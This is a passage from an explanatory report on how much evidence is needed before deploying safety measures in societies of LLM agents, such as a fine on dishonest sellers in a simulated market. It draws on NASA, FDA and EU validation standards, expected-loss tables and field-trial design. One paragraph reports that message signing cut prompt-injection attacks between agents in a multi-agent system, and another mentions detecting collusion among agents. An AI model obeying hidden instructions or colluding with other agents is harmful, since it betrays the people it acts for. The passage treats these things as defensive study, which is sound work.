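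NASA suggests counting a cost above 5% of a programme's budget as moderate and one above 10% as significant. If a failed fine would cost the market's operator 8% of its budget, a decision based only on simulation would be rated "high", but the same decision would be rated "low" if it also drew on some test data from the real market. The simulation therefore doesn't have to be as good when field data is collected.

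NASA also grades how well a team has validated a simulation, from 0 to 4. Level 1 requires a sound concept for the intended use. Level 2 requires a favourable comparison with measurements from a similar system. Level 3 requires a favourable comparison with the real system in a representative environment. Level 4 requires one with the real system in its operating environment, and "validation points completely span the domain of operation". A team may instead compare its simulation with a more detailed one, but only if the more detailed simulation meets the conditions for the same level.

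The last condition matters for CoordX World, which its designers tuned to resemble Emergence World, another simulated town. That resemblance can't raise CoordX World above level 1 unless somebody has validated Emergence World against real agents. New interventions are a problem for any simulator. If nobody has ever fined sellers in the real market, there are no measurements to compare with the simulated response, so the fine lies outside what NASA calls the domain of validation.

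NASA requires, at a minimum, "some overlap between the uncertainty intervals around the means" for a favourable comparison between simulated and real results. This criterion would be too weak for noisy agent simulations. With five runs, the intervals can be so wide that they overlap with almost any real measurement, so researchers could meet the criterion more easily by doing fewer runs. NASA also requires teams to define a favourable comparison, and for agent simulations that definition should include an equivalence margin.

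Medical regulators use a similar approach. According to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, the main principle of V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for computer models of medical devices, is that "the level of credibility required is commensurate with model risk". Model risk combines the model's influence on a decision with the consequences of getting that decision wrong, as in NASA's table.

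The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on this standard in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). In the agency's 2024 webinar on this guidance, FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Verification checks that the software implements the model correctly. Calibration adjusts the model to fit known data. Validation compares the model with independent data, so it "does require real-world observations of some kind". Reproducing CoordX World's results with its own code would help verify the software but would not validate the model.

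This guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, and its Federal Register notice (2023) excludes machine learning. A later draft, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), applies the same approach to AI models that inform decisions about drugs. The draft says that checks on a model should be "commensurate with the AI model risk" and illustrates this with two invented cases.

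In one case, an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a potentially life-threatening side effect. The model has high influence and an error could have severe consequences, so the model risk is high. In the other, an AI system checks how full every vial of a drug is, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. An error would still be serious, but the second check lowers the model's influence, so the risk is medium. The operator of the second-hand market could lower its risk in the same way by having people review a sample of the fines.

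A simulation with several components needs evidence for each component and for the complete simulation. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* calls for both in simulated clinical trials, which it divides into six submodels. In the simulated market, researchers could separately check how the agents bargain, how often buyers notice a fault and whether the detection program recognises collusion. They would still have to test the whole market, because realistic parts can interact unrealistically.

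Rules for automated vehicles also cover assessment of the simulator itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has a part headed "Principles for credibility assessment for using virtual toolchain in ADS [automated driving system] validation", followed by a part on reporting once vehicles are in service. A UN regulation on driver assistance systems contains similar principles for simulated tests, alongside specifications for physical ones.

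None of these rules was written for simulated societies of LLM agents, and no equation for human or AI behaviour is as reliable as the physics in an engineering model. NASA still applies its approach to AI models that predict how a real system will respond. It notes that even "open" models often come without their training data, which can make them hard or impossible to evaluate. That is a reason to demand more comparison with real outcomes, which inspecting the model can't replace.

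### Validation of LLM simulations and official evaluation rules

Research on LLM societies has only begun to meet such standards. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg reviewed the literature and found that many studies relied only on subjective judgements of whether the agents were believable. They concluded that even the most rigorous validation didn't adequately show that the simulations matched real systems. Researchers clearly improved on judging believability when they compared the simulation of the forum Voat with 30 periods of real activity.

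A simulator can match normal behaviour and still mispredict the effect of an intervention. Suppose two simulators both produce the real market's 15 false descriptions per run, but sellers lie because it is profitable in the first and misread the condition of their goods in the second. A fine would reduce false descriptions much more in the first. The wording of a task can matter as much as the incentives, as GovSim's two equivalent games showed.

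A better test would use an intervention from the past. If the real market once introduced a fee for repeated complaints, researchers could fit the simulator only to data from before the fee, predict the fee's effect and compare the prediction with what happened. They should also check whether the language model's training data included the outcome.

Official guidance for AI models also addresses the gap between tests and use. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to evaluating their most capable models with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and to monitoring the models after release. In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) calls for performance "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and for a record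 of how far the results generalise.

The Code and the framework don't specify how many runs or field trials the market's operator would need. The Code applies to model developers, who can't test every market where customers will use their models. An operator that relies on a developer's evaluation would still have to examine its own rules and mix of agents.

### The decision as expected loss

The evidence needed before deployment depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. One way to weigh them is to list the possible outcomes of deploying, multiply the gain or loss from each by its probability, and add the results. Waiting needs the same calculation, because the harm the intervention is meant to prevent continues in the meantime.

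Suppose a fine that works would be worth $9,000 a month after costs, a useless one would cost $1,000 a month, and one that backfires would do $30,000 of harm a month, for example by driving away honest sellers. The operator puts the probabilities of these outcomes at 50%, 30% and 20%. The 20% chance of backfiring is higher than the 5% or 6% calculated earlier because that calculation covered only false descriptions, not side effects.

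The operator plans for one year. It could introduce the fine everywhere at once, or first spend $5,000 on a three-month trial in a tenth of its markets. Assume for now that the trial always gives the right answer. The results, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Choice | Fine works | No effect | Fine backfires | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt everywhere, withdraw after two months if it doesn't work | 108 | −2 | −60 | 41.4 |
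| Adopt everywhere, with no way to withdraw for a year | 108 | −12 | −360 | −21.6 |
| Trial first, then adopt everywhere only if it works | 78.7 | −5.3 | −14 | 35.0 |

The same evidence justifies adopting the fine immediately if the operator can withdraw it quickly, but not if the operator must keep it for a year. Immediate adoption is better than the trial only if the operator can both recognise a failure and withdraw the fine within about three months.

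Some damage also remains after a fine is withdrawn. If a backfiring fine permanently cost the operator another $36,000 in lost trade, but only a tenth of that when confined to the trial, the trial would become the better choice. However, if a working fine had a one-in-five chance of failing the trial, the trial's expected value would fall to about $27,000, and the lasting damage would have to exceed about $81,000 to justify running it.

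These probabilities are judgements, so the operator should check whether reasonable changes to them would alter its choice. Expected values also let one person's gain offset another's loss. In a market, the operator may collect the gains while sellers pay mistaken fines, so the operator should count harm to others as well as its own costs. For harms as severe as deaths, an acceptable average may not justify the risk.

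### Strong evidence first, or cheap measures now

People who demand strong evidence before any deployment worry about false confidence. A company may remove human reviewers or give agents more freedom because a measure appears to work in simulation. Measures can also be harder to withdraw than planned once staff and software depend on them. And the people who test a measure often have a stake in its success, as with CoordX.

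One argument for acting on weak evidence is that agents already operate without the measure, so requiring a long trial before adding a log or blocking an unused tool would leave a known risk in place. Some protections also depend little on predicting behaviour accurately. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a six-agent system in which signing messages and cleaning them at the boundaries between agents cut successful attacks by hidden instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%. A company could reasonably adopt such a measure before anyone knows exactly how much it helps in other systems, provided that legitimate work continues.

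What matters most is whether the new measure adds to existing protection or replaces it. Suppose human reviewers catch 80 of every 100 frauds, and a filter catches half of all frauds in simulation but only a tenth in practice. If the filter and the reviewers make independent errors, these are the numbers of frauds that get through:

| Arrangement | If the filter catches 50% | If the filter catches 10% |
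|---|---|---|
| Reviewers only | 20 | 20 |
| Filter and reviewers | 10 | 18 |
| Filter only | 50 | 90 |

If the simulation was badly wrong, adding a filter alongside the reviewers would still help, but replacing the reviewers with it would be a disaster. Weak evidence can therefore justify adding a cheap, reversible measure but not removing a protection that works. This holds only if the new measure does little harm itself. Fines, for example, can punish honest sellers, and reviewers may become careless because they trust the filter.

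NASA relies heavily on models partly because its missions are often one of a kind, whereas commercial aviation can reduce risk with many hours of test flights. Most groups of AI agents are more like commercial aircraft, because a company can start with a few agents and small payments. This is another argument for cautious early use. A measure meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe is different, because its first failure in the field could allow that catastrophe to happen.

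### Collecting evidence in the field

Real trials with several AI agents have mostly studied what agents do rather than how well safety measures work. Anthropic's Project Deal was close to a real version of the second-hand market. As Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe it, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling real goods on behalf of 69 employees and closed 186 deals. People represented by stronger models got better results, and those with weaker agents didn't notice, so a satisfaction survey could have missed the disadvantage.

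In a more controlled sequel, Project Swap, the choice of model affected negotiations more than the instructions did. In another project, which has run for more than a year, AI Digest gives agents from several developers real-world goals, a shared chat and internet access. These projects can reveal actions that simulator designers didn't think of. But researchers would need comparable groups with and without a fine to estimate its effect.

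The operator should begin by recording the outcomes it expects and how it will measure them. For example, it could predict that the fine will reduce false descriptions by a third, with an interval that allows for simulator error, and that sales will fall by no more than 5%. If the result falls outside the interval, the operator can't explain the failure away by changing the prediction. After several interventions, the operator could also use these records to estimate the simulator's typical error.

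The next step is shadow operation, in which the program checks real sales and records which sellers it would have fined, without fining anyone. Suppose it flags 90% of false descriptions and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. In the simulation, 5% of descriptions are false, so about 30% of the fines would hit honest sellers. If only 1% are false in the real market, the program would issue 90 correct fines and 198 mistaken ones per 10,000 sales. With the same error rates, 69% of its fines would then be mistaken, which is far less acceptable.

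To find such errors, people have to inspect a random sample of all sales, including those that the program didn't flag. Shadow operation can show how many honest sellers would be wrongly fined and how much work the appeals would create, but it can't show whether the fine deters anyone, because sellers have no reason to change their behaviour when no fines are imposed.

A limited release then applies real fines in a few markets, with a low maximum fine and staff available to reverse mistakes. It tests practical steps such as payments and appeals, and gives sellers their first chance to react. The operator shouldn't choose only its quietest markets, or the release will reveal little about the difficult ones.

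To measure the effect, the operator should assign the fine at random to whole markets. Randomising sellers within a market can be very misleading, because they affect one another. Suppose each group of sellers makes 10 false descriptions per 100 sales before the trial. The fined sellers then drop to 6, while the others take over the dishonest trade and rise to 14. The difference of 8 between the groups looks like a large effect, but if both groups make the same number of sales, the overall rate is still 10 per 100.

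Testing only part of a market can hide harm. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. A trial that gave it to one station in each pair would not have shown this increase.

When an operator randomises markets, the unit of analysis is the market, for the same reason that it is the run in a simulation. A trial with ten thousand sellers in two markets still has only one market per condition. Matching similar markets before assigning the fine can reduce the number of markets needed. An operator with few markets can also switch the fine on and off in each one in a random order, but sellers may remain cautious after the fine ends, which would make its effect look smaller. Sellers who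 work in several markets can carry their behaviour from one to another, so the operator may have to randomise groups of markets instead.

The operator also needs to decide before launch what would make it withdraw the fine. Suppose a market normally has two serious disputes a week, occurring independently at a steady rate. An alarm set at 14 or more disputes in four weeks would go off by chance in about 3% of four-week periods, which means about a 36% chance of at least one false alarm over a year. If the dispute rate doubled, the alarm would go off within the first four weeks 73% of the time. This risk of a false alarm may be acceptable if an alarm only pauses the fine for a few days, but not if the pause leaves the market unprotected.

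Someone must have the authority to stop the fine without waiting for a meeting, and the operator should practise withdrawing it before it needs to. Monitoring should continue after a successful trial because the agents and their models will change. The FDA calls for similar maintenance of AI models whose performance may shift as new data arrive. When many sellers move to a new model, the operator could repeat the shadow test and pause the fine in a few randomly chosen markets to see whether it still has an effect.
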